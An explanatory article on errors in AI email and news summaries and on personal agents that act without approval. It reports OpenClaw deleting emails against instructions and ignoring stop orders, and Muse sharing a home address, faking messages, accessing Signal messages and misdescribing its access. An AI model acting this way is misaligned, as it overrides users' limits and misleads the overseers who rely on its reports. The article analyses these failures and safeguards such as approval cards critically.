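- Dana, the head of communications, thinks 400 is enough and wants the results out before the council votes on 3 March.
- Ines, the charity's lawyer, will look at the data terms by 12 February.

| Error | Line in the summary | What the thread contains |
|---|---|---|
| Lost condition | "Budget approved." | Priya's approval depends on Ines, who has not looked at the terms yet |
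| Flattened disagreement | "The team plans to survey 400 tenants." | Dana wants 400, Tom wants 1,200 and nobody has decided |
| Wrong attribution | "Legal has approved £18,000." | Priya approved the money |
| Mixed-up fields | "Legal will review the terms by 3 March." | The review is due by 12 February, and 3 March is the council vote |
| Fabrication | "Legal is worried about tenants' privacy." | Ines has expressed no worry |

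None of the five lines would look odd in a morning briefing. "Budget approved" is the hardest to catch because Priya did approve the budget, so the line will match the writer's memory if she remembers the thread at all. The made-up worry is easier to catch, at least for someone suspicious enough to search the thread for "privacy".

Real assistants make all of these mistakes. Many examples come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, in which journalists checked assistants' answers to questions about the news. In one answer, ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024. According to the source, 219 events were recorded, 29 of them had enough information to be investigated, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. Leaving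 out the 29 changes the share from 86% to 11% and would give a reader nearly the opposite impression of the research.

When someone asked Copilot what China exports, it drew on an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but mentioned only one of them. ChatGPT attributed a remark by Yulia Svyrydenko, one of President Zelensky's ministers, to Zelensky himself, although the article it cited had the right name.

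Changing the order of two events can be as damaging as changing a name. The BBC asked ChatGPT about Peter Sullivan, a British man who had spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT answered that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the police had done so while the appeal was still under way. The journalist who checked the answer thought it unfair to the police and expected it to draw a complaint if published. A newsletter writer who took the sentence from her assistant would receive that complaint.

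Fabrications include invented quotations, some of which the journalist Peter Vandermeersch went on to publish in his newsletter.

### Tests in which the model receives the text

To measure how well a model summarises, researchers need to compare its summaries with the original texts. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates AI products, did this with Apple's model and published the results in February 2026 as *On-Device Foundational Biases*. The model, which has about three billion parameters, is small enough to run on a phone.

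One part of the test used 900 short scenarios that left open which of two people a fact applied to. In an example from The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, one of two clients has tested positive and one is gay, but the text does not specify which one tested positive. Apple's model attributed the positive test to the gay client. Across all 900 scenarios, it invented such a link 15% of the time, and 72% of the invented links followed a common stereotype.

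This misattribution is worse than picking between two people at random, because Apple's model tended to be wrong about the people readers might already suspect. That makes its mistakes more believable, so readers are less likely to check them.

Another part of the test used more than 70,000 scenarios with two people in different jobs and an ambiguous "he" or "she". The model assigned the pronoun to one of the two people in 77% of cases, and two-thirds of those choices matched a gender stereotype, such as a male surgeon and a female nurse. The 77% rate is much higher than the 15% rate, perhaps because human readers make the same guess without noticing and the model learned from human writing.

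The model also left out some ethnicities more often than others. AI Forensics wrote 200 news stories that mentioned the main character's ethnicity, made four versions of each and had the model summarise every version ten times. The summaries kept the ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white, 64% when black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian. Even if every summary were accurate, someone who read hundreds of them would get a distorted idea of whose ethnicity mattered to the story.

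AI Forensics wrote the scenarios to be ambiguous, whereas most emails make it clear who did what, so the 15% is not an error rate for ordinary mail. The researchers also tested the model through Apple's interface for app developers, so the finished notification feature may perform differently. Apple may have changed the model since then. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) reported in June that the company planned to use a model based on Google's Gemini in iOS 27.

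An earlier paper, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), compared 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models with the originals, looking for conclusions that were broader than the study supported. In an invented example, "the drug reduced pain in 60 adults at one hospital" might become "the drug reduces pain". The summary leaves out who took part and where, and turns a result about 60 people into a claim about everyone.

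Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so the next version won't necessarily fix the problem. But the newer models, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dated from early 2025, and developers have replaced them several times since, so the percentages can't be applied to today's assistants.

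The result matters for email because "provided legal signs off" limits a claim in Priya's message, just as "in 60 adults" does in a research paper. Both phrases are grammatically optional, and a sentence is shorter and sounds more certain without them. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a less likely next word. People who read summaries in Gmail or on an iPhone normally can't change that setting.

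### Tests in which the assistant finds its own sources

The EBU and BBC study measured something different, because the assistants had to find information about the news before writing an answer. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers.

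They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, or 81% when minor problems are included. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers. Some linked to a page that did not support the claim, for example, or had no link at all. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while none of the other three assistants was above 25%. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, with little difference between the four assistants, and 14% lacked context that a reader needed. The 45% has often been cited as the rate at which AI gets the news wrong, though it also includes problems with sourcing and context.

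Even the 20% includes errors other than faulty summaries. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope after he died in April 2025, and one of them, Copilot, gave the date of his death in the same answer. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. An assistant could make that mistake even if it summarised the article accurately, because the article was out of date.

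A personal assistant both summarises text it is given and searches for answers. When it summarises a thread that is open on the screen, the tests by AI Forensics and by Peters and Chin-Yee are the closer comparison. When the user asks "where are we with the survey?", the assistant has to search the mailbox and may return last month's answer, much as Copilot returned a 2006 vaccine trial.

Excluding problems with sources, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combined articles from different dates when a story was still developing. Many email threads are like the earthquake coverage in that later messages may correct earlier ones. The planning officer's figure of 340 homes, for example, was correct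 for about a week.

One broadcaster found significant problems in 26% of the answers it checked, and another found them in 67%. The gap may partly reflect how well the assistants handle each language and how strict the journalists were. The raters also worked for organisations with a stake in the outcome, since the same report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. Still, their examples are specific enough for anyone to check, and an error such as naming Francis as the current pope is an error regardless of the rater's bias.

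The journalists said that checking a single answer could take several hours. Separate BBC research from the same time found that just over a third of British adults completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. It also found that 42% of adults would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. A newsletter writer can expose her own sources to the same risk. If her assistant garbles what the planning officer wrote, some of her readers will blame him.

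### How much better the summaries have become

When Apple brought news summaries back, it claimed to have improved them, but it seems to have published little detail about how. Ryan Christoffel wrote in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* that he had come across about one inaccurate summary a week under iOS 18 but could not remember any in the months since the feature's return. If errors had continued at random about once a week, the probability of eight weeks without one would have been e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%, so either the summaries he saw had improved or he had stopped looking as closely.

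TechRadar's Swedish-language column *Jag har stängt av den här Apple Intelligence-funktionen i iOS 26* acknowledges that Apple seems to have improved the summary feature. But when it summarised several messages or a long text, it often missed important details, more often than it made outright errors. The reviewer ended up reading both the summaries and the messages, which took longer than having no summaries, and turned the feature off.

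These two accounts are compatible, because Christoffel could have noticed a missing detail only by opening the original notification.

The BBC's figures are a better measure of progress, because the BBC had run a similar test six months before the international one. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. This comparison may understate the improvement, because the first test used paid versions of three of the four assistants, while the second used only free versions.

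The gain in accuracy alone was small. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Treating the answers as independent, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 362 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 237) ≈ 0.037

so the 95% range for the improvement runs from about −1 to 13 percentage points, and chance could explain all of it. Missing context, which is the closest the study comes to counting omissions, fell from 22% to 13%. The same calculation gives a range of 3 to 15 points, so that improvement is probably real. Gemini contributed most to it, going from 36% to 5%, while Copilot and Perplexity stayed at roughly 24% and 14%. On this evidence, omissions are not beyond repair, but better models did not fix them in every product.

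Developers who report that their summaries have become more accurate may not be counting omissions at all. Many tests of summaries measure faithfulness, the share of statements in the summary that the source supports. A summary also needs coverage, which is the share of the points the reader needs that the summary keeps. Suppose the thread about the tenant survey contains eight such points, and the summary has three statements, all of them correct. Its faithfulness is 100% and its coverage is 3/8, or about 38%. (Whether "Budget approved" counts as correct depends on how strict the checker is.)

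A developer can raise the accuracy score by leaving more out of the summaries. If each statement has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a summary with ten statements has a 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, chance of containing no errors. With three statements, the chance rises to 0.97³, or about 91%. The score improves even though the model is just as likely to get each statement wrong, and the reader learns less.

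Copilot's results in the EBU and BBC study partly fit this. It gave the shortest answers of the four assistants and used the fewest direct quotations. Only 4% of its answers with quotations had significant problems with the quotations, compared with 12% overall. But 23% of its answers had problems with missing context, compared with about 10% for each of the others, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this to the short answers. Despite its brevity, Copilot was only about as accurate overall as the other assistants.

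Buyers would learn much more from a test that scored errors and omissions separately, counting how many statements in the summary are wrong and how many of the source's conditions, deadlines and objections are missing. Counting omissions is more work because someone has to read the whole source.

### Making a summary easier to check

A summary is easier to check if each statement links to its source. *TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a program for reading research papers that does this, using GPT-4o. It shows a short summary of every paragraph and builds each section's summary from those. When the reader points at the end of a statement, the program displays the passage it came from. Five computer science researchers compared it with an ordinary PDF reader, which is too few to establish how often people would catch a mistake.

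In the thread about the survey, a writer who clicked a link of this kind would see at once that the review date was wrong, because the link would open Ines's message, which says 12 February. The writer would also see that "Budget approved" left out a condition, since the condition is in the same sentence as the approval. But a link beside the planning officer's figure of "340 homes" would not have helped, because it would have opened last week's email, which gave that number without reservation. His request to wait was in a different message.

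*TreeReader* partly addresses this by giving every paragraph its own summary, so no part of the paper disappears completely. The equivalent for email would be one line per message. Models tend to miss details in long texts, so Zhang and colleagues summarise in layers, which leaves less text to process at each step. But each extra layer can also lose a caveat, so a reader who sees only the top layer may be no better off.

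A cruder method of finding conditions doesn't need a language model. The program could search each thread for expressions such as "provided", "unless", "until", "subject to" and "not before", and print the sentences that contain them, unaltered, under the summary. This would have caught Priya's condition, and the officer's request too if he asked the writer to wait "until" he had checked. It would also print many irrelevant sentences and miss a request such as "could you sit on this one for me?"

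## Asking before acting: a deleted inbox and Claude Duet

A summary can also drop a condition that the user set for the assistant. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue posted on X about an agent that had started clearing out her inbox, although she had told it to check with her first. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, a field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* reproduces the post.

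The agent was OpenClaw, a program that people run on their own computers to let a language model use their files and accounts. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and ended the request with "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that this worked for weeks on a test inbox where little was at stake. When she connected her main inbox, the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

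Yue noticed while it was happening. The screenshots on Willison's blog show her asking the agent at 6:00 pm to describe what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and told it again in capitals at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini in her home that hosted it.

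She explained afterwards that her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", during which her instruction got lost.

### How condensing a conversation can remove an instruction

Compaction shortens a long conversation so that it still fits in the model's context window. Anthropic added it to its Claude apps in November 2025, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe it as summarising earlier messages when a chat approaches its limit. For an agent working through an inbox, the process goes roughly like this:

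1. The software gives the model the whole conversation so far, including the user's request, the model's earlier commands and whatever those commands returned.
2. The model writes a command, such as one to fetch the next 50 emails. The software runs it and adds the emails to the conversation.
3. These two steps repeat until the conversation nearly fills the window. Yue's request is still there, but it is 19 words among many thousands.
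4. The software has a model summarise the older part of the conversation and puts the summary in its place. An unlucky summary might read: "The user wants old emails archived or deleted. 450 reviewed so far."
5. The model writes its next command on the basis of that summary and the most recent emails.

The invented summary in step 4 keeps the task but omits the condition, so the model no longer has any instruction to wait. Deleting old emails is then a reasonable next command, because the user wants them deleted.

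Some made-up but plausible numbers show why the problem didn't appear in the test inbox. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and an email takes up 400. An inbox of 100 emails uses a fifth of the window, so the software never has to condense anything, however many weeks the test lasts. An inbox of 5,000 emails would fill the window ten times over. If the instruction had an independent 95% chance of surviving each of ten rounds of condensing, it would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving them all. Yue sensibly tried the agent on an unimportant inbox first, but the problem depended on the inbox's size, and her real inbox was much larger.

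Research on coding agents makes her explanation more credible. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes a study, *Overeager Coding Agents*, that covered about 7,500 runs of four products. In the comparison tests, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never went beyond what the user had asked for when given a sentence requiring the user's consent. Without that sentence, it did so in 17.1% of the tests. An instruction to ask first can therefore work very well while the model has it, which also makes losing it harmful. These were programming tasks, so the 17.1% figure can't be applied to email.

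Still, nobody has confirmed the cause from OpenClaw's records. CoClaw, an unofficial community site, notes that the explanation rests on Yue's account. She was not entirely sure of it herself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a post in which she wrote that she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's settings files, but might have missed something.

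Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop. Her messages were new, so they should not have been lost in a summary. The software may have held them until the current job finished. If the model had already started a command that repeats until no old mail is left, the computer would keep running it without further input from the model, and a message to the model would make no difference. A user needs a way to halt the program itself, and Yue had to go to another room to do that.

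### Claude Duet's approval requests

Yue's request to wait was text that the model had to receive and act on. Developers can instead build the rule into the software, using a separate program that holds any command the model writes to delete an email until the user presses a button. With such a program between OpenClaw and her mail, Yue would have received a puzzling request on her phone after the instruction was lost, and OpenClaw would have deleted nothing.

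The coding study also offers some support for this approach. OpenHands, a product built around asking permission to continue, went beyond the request in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products. The products differ in other ways, so the permission requests may not explain the whole gap. Changing the model within a single product changed the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points.

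Claude Duet keeps its approval requests outside the model. This is necessary because users give it tasks in what Mint's *Meet Claude Duet* calls a single continuous conversation, and a conversation that never ends will outgrow any context window.

Duet gives morning briefings, regularly checks the user's accounts and follows up on threads that have gone quiet, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* reports that only the user can mark a task as complete, so a task that Duet wrongly treats as finished at least stays on the list.

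When an action needs permission, the user receives a card. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, explains that the card shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, including the recipients. Because the card sits outside the model, nothing the model reads in an email or on a web page can answer it. Another automated check, also outside the model, assesses whether each action matches what the user intended.

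The table combines Pogorelec's account with Anthropic's launch statement. The requirement to ask before logging in to a site comes from Punto Informatico's *Claude Duet*.

| Rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ask first | Sending a message, making a payment, signing a document, deleting anything, logging in |
| Ask every single time | Actions such as payments and creating an account |
| Share only with explicit consent | Private information such as health and financial details |
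| Never share, even on request | Passwords and other credentials, full card and bank account numbers, government ID numbers |
| Never do, even with approval | Access someone else's account, trade securities, move money between bank accounts |

For actions that don't need a card, Duet relies on a classifier that Anthropic calls auto mode, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*. Anthropic also uses it in Claude Code, where it is meant to block destructive or irreversible actions and anything outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) adds that Claude Code goes back to asking about each action after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

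The rule on messages is less clear than it looks in the table. At launch, Anthropic described Duet as designed to ask before it "sends a message", without exceptions. In Pogorelec's later account of the safeguards, the requirement covers "potentially sensitive messages". If the narrower wording is accurate, software has to identify which messages are sensitive. The reply "Thanks, we'll go with 340 on Tuesday" contains no health information or card number, but the newsletter writer should not send it to the planning officer.

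### What a correct approval request can still miss

Even if Duet showed the writer a card for that reply, she might approve it, because the recipient is right, the sentence is polite and the figure matches her notes. But the officer has asked her to hold the figure, and the card doesn't show his email. Anthropic acknowledges that Duet can misread conversations and misjudge priorities, and either mistake can lead to a clear request to do the wrong thing. She would be more likely to notice the problem if the card showed the incoming message beside the reply.

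Anthropic also warns that its checks on outgoing information may miss something sensitive or block something harmless. When they block a message, Duet can remove the offending part and submit a new version for approval. An instruction in the conversation to send private information may also count as consent, so some of the protection depends on how software interprets what the user wrote. The check on the user's intentions has a similar weakness if it works from a version of the conversation that the software has condensed.

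The company is frank about approval fatigue, the tendency to accept requests without reading them when there are many. It calls this "a serious issue" and plans to keep adjusting how often Duet asks. A little algebra shows how much depends on it. Let m be the chance that the software fails to ask about an action the user doesn't want, and a the chance that the user approves the action when asked. The share of unwanted actions that go through is then

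m + (1 − m) × a

If the software fails to ask about 5% of the actions it shouldn't take, and an attentive user approves 20% of the rest, 24% go through. If a tired user approves 90%, about 90% go through, and making the software always ask would hardly change that. According to Help Net Security, developers approve 97% of the requests in Claude Code. This suggests how quickly saying yes becomes routine, although most of the requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't measure how often users approve actions they should reject.

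Yue's 200 emails show how hard it is to decide how many deletions one request should cover. A separate card for each deletion, at five seconds per card, would have taken her about 17 minutes, and she would probably have stopped reading long before the end. A single card for all 200 would take one tap, but few people would read the whole list. Anthropic has tried the broader kind of approval in its browser extension, where users have been able since November 2025 to approve a plan and let Claude carry out all of it without asking again.

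No one appears to have independently tested Duet's approval system yet. Access is still limited, and CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reports that Anthropic is sending out invitations in waves. How approvals work in everyday use is better documented for Meta's agent, Muse.

### A keyboard sale in Toronto

In late September, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace to see whether it could spare him the bargaining (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*).

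Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises what the Guardian learned from Robb and the buyer, Usman. When Usman asked whether the keyboard was available, Muse immediately said yes. They agreed on a price, and Muse sent him Robb's address. Some hours later, Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside. Muse replied, "yep I'm here!" Nobody came out, and the family left after 20 minutes. An hour later, Muse sent Usman an apology, claiming Robb had been "tied up". Usman believed throughout that he was writing to Robb, who knew nothing about it.

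Muse was supposed to ask before sending such messages. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), however, Robb had a standing setting for Marketplace messages, which he says allowed Muse to arrange the pickup. He had expected Muse to ask again before anyone came to his home. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* distinguishes permission for a task from approval of each action within it, but notes that Robb's screenshots don't establish why Muse gave out the address.

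If the setting was the cause, this failure happened because Robb's permission, which was still in effect, was too broad, whereas Yue's happened because a precise instruction was lost. A program that checks only the type of action would treat "yes, it's available" and a home address the same way, since both are replies on Marketplace. Telling them apart requires checking the content, as Duet does with outgoing messages, and that kind of check makes mistakes.

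Duet's rules might not have protected Robb. The published lists of what Duet must never share don't mention home addresses. Robb had also entered his address as the pickup location, though he says he never allowed Muse to pass it on. A buyer needs to know the pickup location, so software could treat entering it as consent to share it. Robb presumably meant that the buyer could have the address once he had agreed to the sale.

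Asking Robb to approve each message would have worked unusually well here. The statement that he was at home was fabricated, and only he could have spotted that at a glance. The writer who approves a reply about 340 homes can't tell that it's wrong, because the fact that contradicts it is in an email she hasn't read.

Robb told Muse off, according to the headline of TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. The reprimand may have helped, but it is another instruction in a conversation, and changing the Marketplace setting would be more reliable.

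### Permissions that reach further than the user expects

Robb's case is not the only one. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done without being asked, and The Straits Times published its report under the title *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. One employee wrote that the agent had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another, who had never discussed banking with Muse, received two bank balances and feared they were somebody else's. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. Meta called the examples isolated incidents and attributed many of the apparent mix-ups to invented content.

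One employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she had not connected to Muse. Reuters, Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, then tested Muse's access to Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone, Muse got the messages through its permission to read notifications, which users grant during setup. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and tools meant for people with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

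Meta says in its defence that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Even if this is true, someone who allows notifications may not realise that they include the text of private messages. The iPhone result is encouraging because it suggests that a limit can hold when the agent has no permission that bypasses it. Apple has since closed the route on its laptops too. The stakes are higher for a journalist than they were with the reminder about a sister, because a source who insists on Signal has a reason to and won't expect the conversation to appear in a morning briefing.

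An agent's account of what it has read may be wrong. Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., noticed that Meta's Muse agent had suggested an article based on a private text conversation. Muse's reply was that it had access only to notifications, not to his chat history. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that he then found Muse copying his message database and that it had already reached row 187,462. How it gained access remains unclear. Muse's reply was generated like any other text, so a user who wants to know what happened needs a log that the model doesn't write.

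### Letting the assistant draft, or letting it send

The case for letting an assistant only draft is that people can undo some mistakes but not others. A user can discard a bad draft or move a wrongly archived email back, provided she notices. Most mail services keep deleted messages in a bin for a while, unless someone or something empties it. But once a reply has reached the planning officer, the writer can only send another one to correct it. If an email gives a buyer an address or a council the name of a source, a correction can't take that information back.

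It still makes sense to let the assistant send some messages unchecked. Suppose that checking a draft takes half a minute, that one draft in 200 is wrong and that the writer would catch half of the wrong ones. She would then prevent one bad message for every 400 drafts she checked. Those checks would take 200 minutes, so they are worthwhile only if a bad message would take longer than that to put right. A muddled reply confirming a coffee might take ten minutes, so she could let the assistant send those. A reply telling the officer that his figure will run on Tuesday could lead to a correction and lose her a source, so she should read such replies however rarely they go wrong.

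Software has to sort messages into these two groups before anyone has read them, which is difficult. Sorting by recipient is cruder than sorting by content but harder to get wrong. The writer could allow automatic replies to a few colleagues and require approval for everyone else, including anyone new. No detector reliably catches every attempt by a stranger to redirect an assistant through an email, so messages to unfamiliar addresses are worth checking even when they seem harmless.

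Existing settings restrict assistants by action, but not necessarily by recipient. For each action Claude can take, Anthropic offers the same three choices as OpenAI does for Dots, including a complete block. Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector could only search and read until July 2026, when it gained the ability to draft, send and organise email. An administrator has to consent to the wider permissions before anyone can use them. Blocking an action is stronger than requiring approval, because a tired user might approve a request without reading it. If Yue's agent had been able to read mail but not delete it, the lost instruction and the runaway loop would not have led to any deleted email.

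Leaving drafts for a person to review also has drawbacks. A buyer who asks about a keyboard at midnight gets no answer until morning, and someone has to read the drafts. Siegler found this so tedious that he now rejects them all. Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what Muse does, even for messages they didn't read.

Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor of information at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that there is "no taking back" data that an agent has already seen. Disconnecting an app from Duet stops new access but leaves whatever the agent has stored in its memory. To remove an old email thread with a source, a writer also has to reset the memory.

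## Drafting a newsletter with a model: journalists' methods and experiments on influence

When a person reviews a draft written by a model, it already has a subject, an opening and an order. This hardly matters in an email reply about meeting for coffee, but it matters in a newsletter because readers assume that the person who signed it also decided what to lead with.

Several journalists have described how they write with a model in enough detail to compare their methods. The methods differ in whether the journalist or the model chooses the subject, the facts, their order and the wording.

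### Methods, from critic to sole author

A model has the least influence when it only comments on a person's draft. For the Columbia Journalism Review article *How journalists can make AI work for them*, the writer had Gemini and ChatGPT criticise earlier versions but wrote all of the text. Criticism can still change an article, but the writer has to make each change and can easily ignore a bad suggestion.

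In about 2024, Shakeel Hashim described in Transformer, his newsletter on AI policy, how he uses Claude in his writing. He gave Claude five of his old articles and had it turn his style into a set of standing instructions. Sometimes he asks it to edit a draft he has written. At other times he gives it an outline in bullet points, asks for a finished article and rewrites almost all of it.

Hashim published one paragraph as an example of an edit that helped more than usual. He had written that a committee's analysis of a Californian bill came out "last week". When Claude tightened the paragraph, it changed this to "recent", which stayed in the final text. He may have wanted that change, and the loss is tiny, but summaries also drop this kind of detail.

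For his weekly roundup, Hashim picks more than 150 articles, and a small program sends each one to Claude for a summary in his style. Claude and another model wrote the program for him. It costs him about $5 a week and saves several hours. He still checks the facts and expands the most important items. In his example, about a new tool from the AI company Hugging Face, his own summary has seven words and Claude's has thirteen. Either would do, though only Claude's names the tool. Hashim says the newsletter's value lies in his selection, which he has not managed to automate. But he says the program lets him spend less time reading the less important articles, so he must decide that an article is unimportant before he has read much of it.

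Jim VandeHei, a co-founder of the news company Axios, starts using Claude before he has an outline. *Writing with AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes long spoken conversations in which Claude takes notes, picks out his best phrases and challenges his assumptions. He and Claude produce a draft only after these conversations. He credits them with the idea and the text of one column, and calls the result a hybrid.

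Alex Heath is the best-known case, though public evidence about his method is limited. After more than a decade at The Verge and other publications, Heath started Sources, a newsletter about the AI race, in September 2025. According to TBPN Digest's *Sources' Alex Heath on breaking scoops, using AI as his editor* (2026), a summary of a February interview, he has trained Claude to write in his voice and now finishes a story in half the time. The summary calls Claude his "first-pass editor", though writing in his voice seems to go beyond editing. In an interview with Puck, excerpted by Roush (2026), the journalist Ian Krietzberg said that Heath reportedly uses AI to draft copy, transcribe and do research. Heath still finds the scoops and does the interviews.

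The newsletter Platformer tried to hand nearly everything over to a model. In the summer of 2026, one of its reporters used Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to build an imitation of the founder, Casey Newton, and wrote about it in *How much of my boss's job can AI do?*. The bot could draw on nearly six years of posts, every edit Newton had made to the reporter's articles and almost a year of the team's private chat. Claude turned the archive into a style guide detailed enough to include the length of Newton's paragraphs.

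Newton accepted the finished bot's first pitch, but the bot broke down halfway through the story. With some help, it later produced what the reporter considered a pretty good column about a White House framework for AI safety. The ending recalls what "I" wrote about the administration in the spring and revises a demand made then. Newton could check his archive for what he had written, but not for whether he now wants to revise the demand. If he had published the column, readers would have held him to the revision.

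The bot was worse at editing than at writing. The reporter found about 95% of the real Newton's comments helpful, but only about 30% of the bot's. One of the bot's unhelpful comments objected to calling an angry post a "dunk". The reporter concluded that Claude is "only a medium-quality editor", but still thought the good comments were worth having because they arrived so quickly.

Comments can be useful even if 70% of them miss the point, because a writer can dismiss 14 bad ones in a couple of minutes, but a draft with that share of bad sentences would be useless. The bot's columns were much better than that, but had about one factual error for every two columns. At three columns a week, someone would have to catch about 78 errors a year.

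Nieman Lab's *Can AI help local newsrooms streamline their newsletters?* (2023) describes a weekday morning newsletter from ARLnow, a local news site in Virginia. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote an introduction and summarised stories by the site's reporters, and the software sent the newsletter without anyone reading it first. About 100 people subscribed, and the owner, Scott Brodbeck, promised to add a human check if the number passed 1,000.

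The threshold makes sense if the harm from an error grows with the number of readers, but a false statement about a named resident can hurt that resident even if only 100 people read it. ARLnow warned subscribers not to rely entirely on the summaries, because the model could miss nuances. It had a worse failure with an audio version of the news, when the automation once failed to pass the day's stories to the model. The model made up stories that Brodbeck thought sounded "pretty convincing".

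| Method | Subject | Facts | Order | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as critic | Writer | Writer | Writer | Writer |
| Hashim's articles | Hashim | Hashim | Hashim's outline | Claude drafts, Hashim rewrites almost all of it |
| Hashim's roundup | Hashim picks the articles | Claude picks from each article, Hashim checks | Hashim | Mostly Claude |
| VandeHei's column | Both, in conversation | Mostly VandeHei | Both | Both |
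| Heath's stories | Heath | Mostly Heath | Unclear | Both |
| Platformer's bot | Bot proposes, Newton accepts | Bot | Bot | Bot |
| ARLnow's newsletter | Reporters, in their own stories | Model picks from each story | Software | Model |

The columns overlap, because whoever writes the first sentence of an item chooses a fact, puts it ahead of the others and words it, all at once.

### The case for letting a model draft

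Hashim admits that a professional editor would be better than Claude. But he works alone, and an editor would be expensive, might not be available on the day he finishes writing, and would need time to read. He argues that his realistic alternative is no editor at all. This is a good argument for someone in his position, but a weaker one for a newsroom that has editors and wants to pay for fewer.

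He also finds it much easier to react to a draft than to turn bullet points into prose, even though he keeps almost none of the draft. Comparing Claude's edit with his own version makes him read his text closely and notice unrelated changes he wants to make. VandeHei values the pushback, which an independent writer otherwise gets only from readers after publication.

Heath says he uses the time he saves for more careful editing, not for more stories. In Cleveland, reporters pass their material to an "AI rewrite desk". Leila Atassi, the editor who runs it day to day, told CJR that they file as many stories a week as before but have gained an extra day for reporting in the field. If the desk halved their writing time, they previously spent two days out of five writing. That is possible, but the figure comes from the person in charge of the experiment. The American Press Institute complained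 that her boss, Chris Quinn, had not explained to readers how AI improves the journalism.

For some publications the choice is between a model's text and nothing. Brodbeck had eight editorial staff for three sites and did not want to take one of them off reporting to write a morning email. He claimed only that the model might be "good enough", not that it was as good as a local journalist with taste. The writer in the Columbia Journalism Review would also make an exception for very simple stories such as match results and company earnings, which leave little room for judgement.

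Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at Fortune, goes furthest. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had used language models for more than 600 stories, according to CJR (2026). In the Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*, he argues that having machines collect raw material for a person to check should be a journalist's dream. He is right that collecting material is often drudgery, but a person checking whether the material is true may not ask what the machine missed.

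Simon, in *Should journalists use AI for writing?*, describes the resulting dispute as polarised and wonders why nobody in it talks about the audience. ARLnow's subscribers provide a little evidence of what audiences think. Brodbeck had heard no explicit complaints about the automated newsletter. Readers did complain about a "Thought of the Day" that the site also generated, which they correctly called nonsense. But a hundred people who signed up for an experiment are easy to please, and they couldn't complain about stories missing from the introduction.

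### How a first draft can fix the frame

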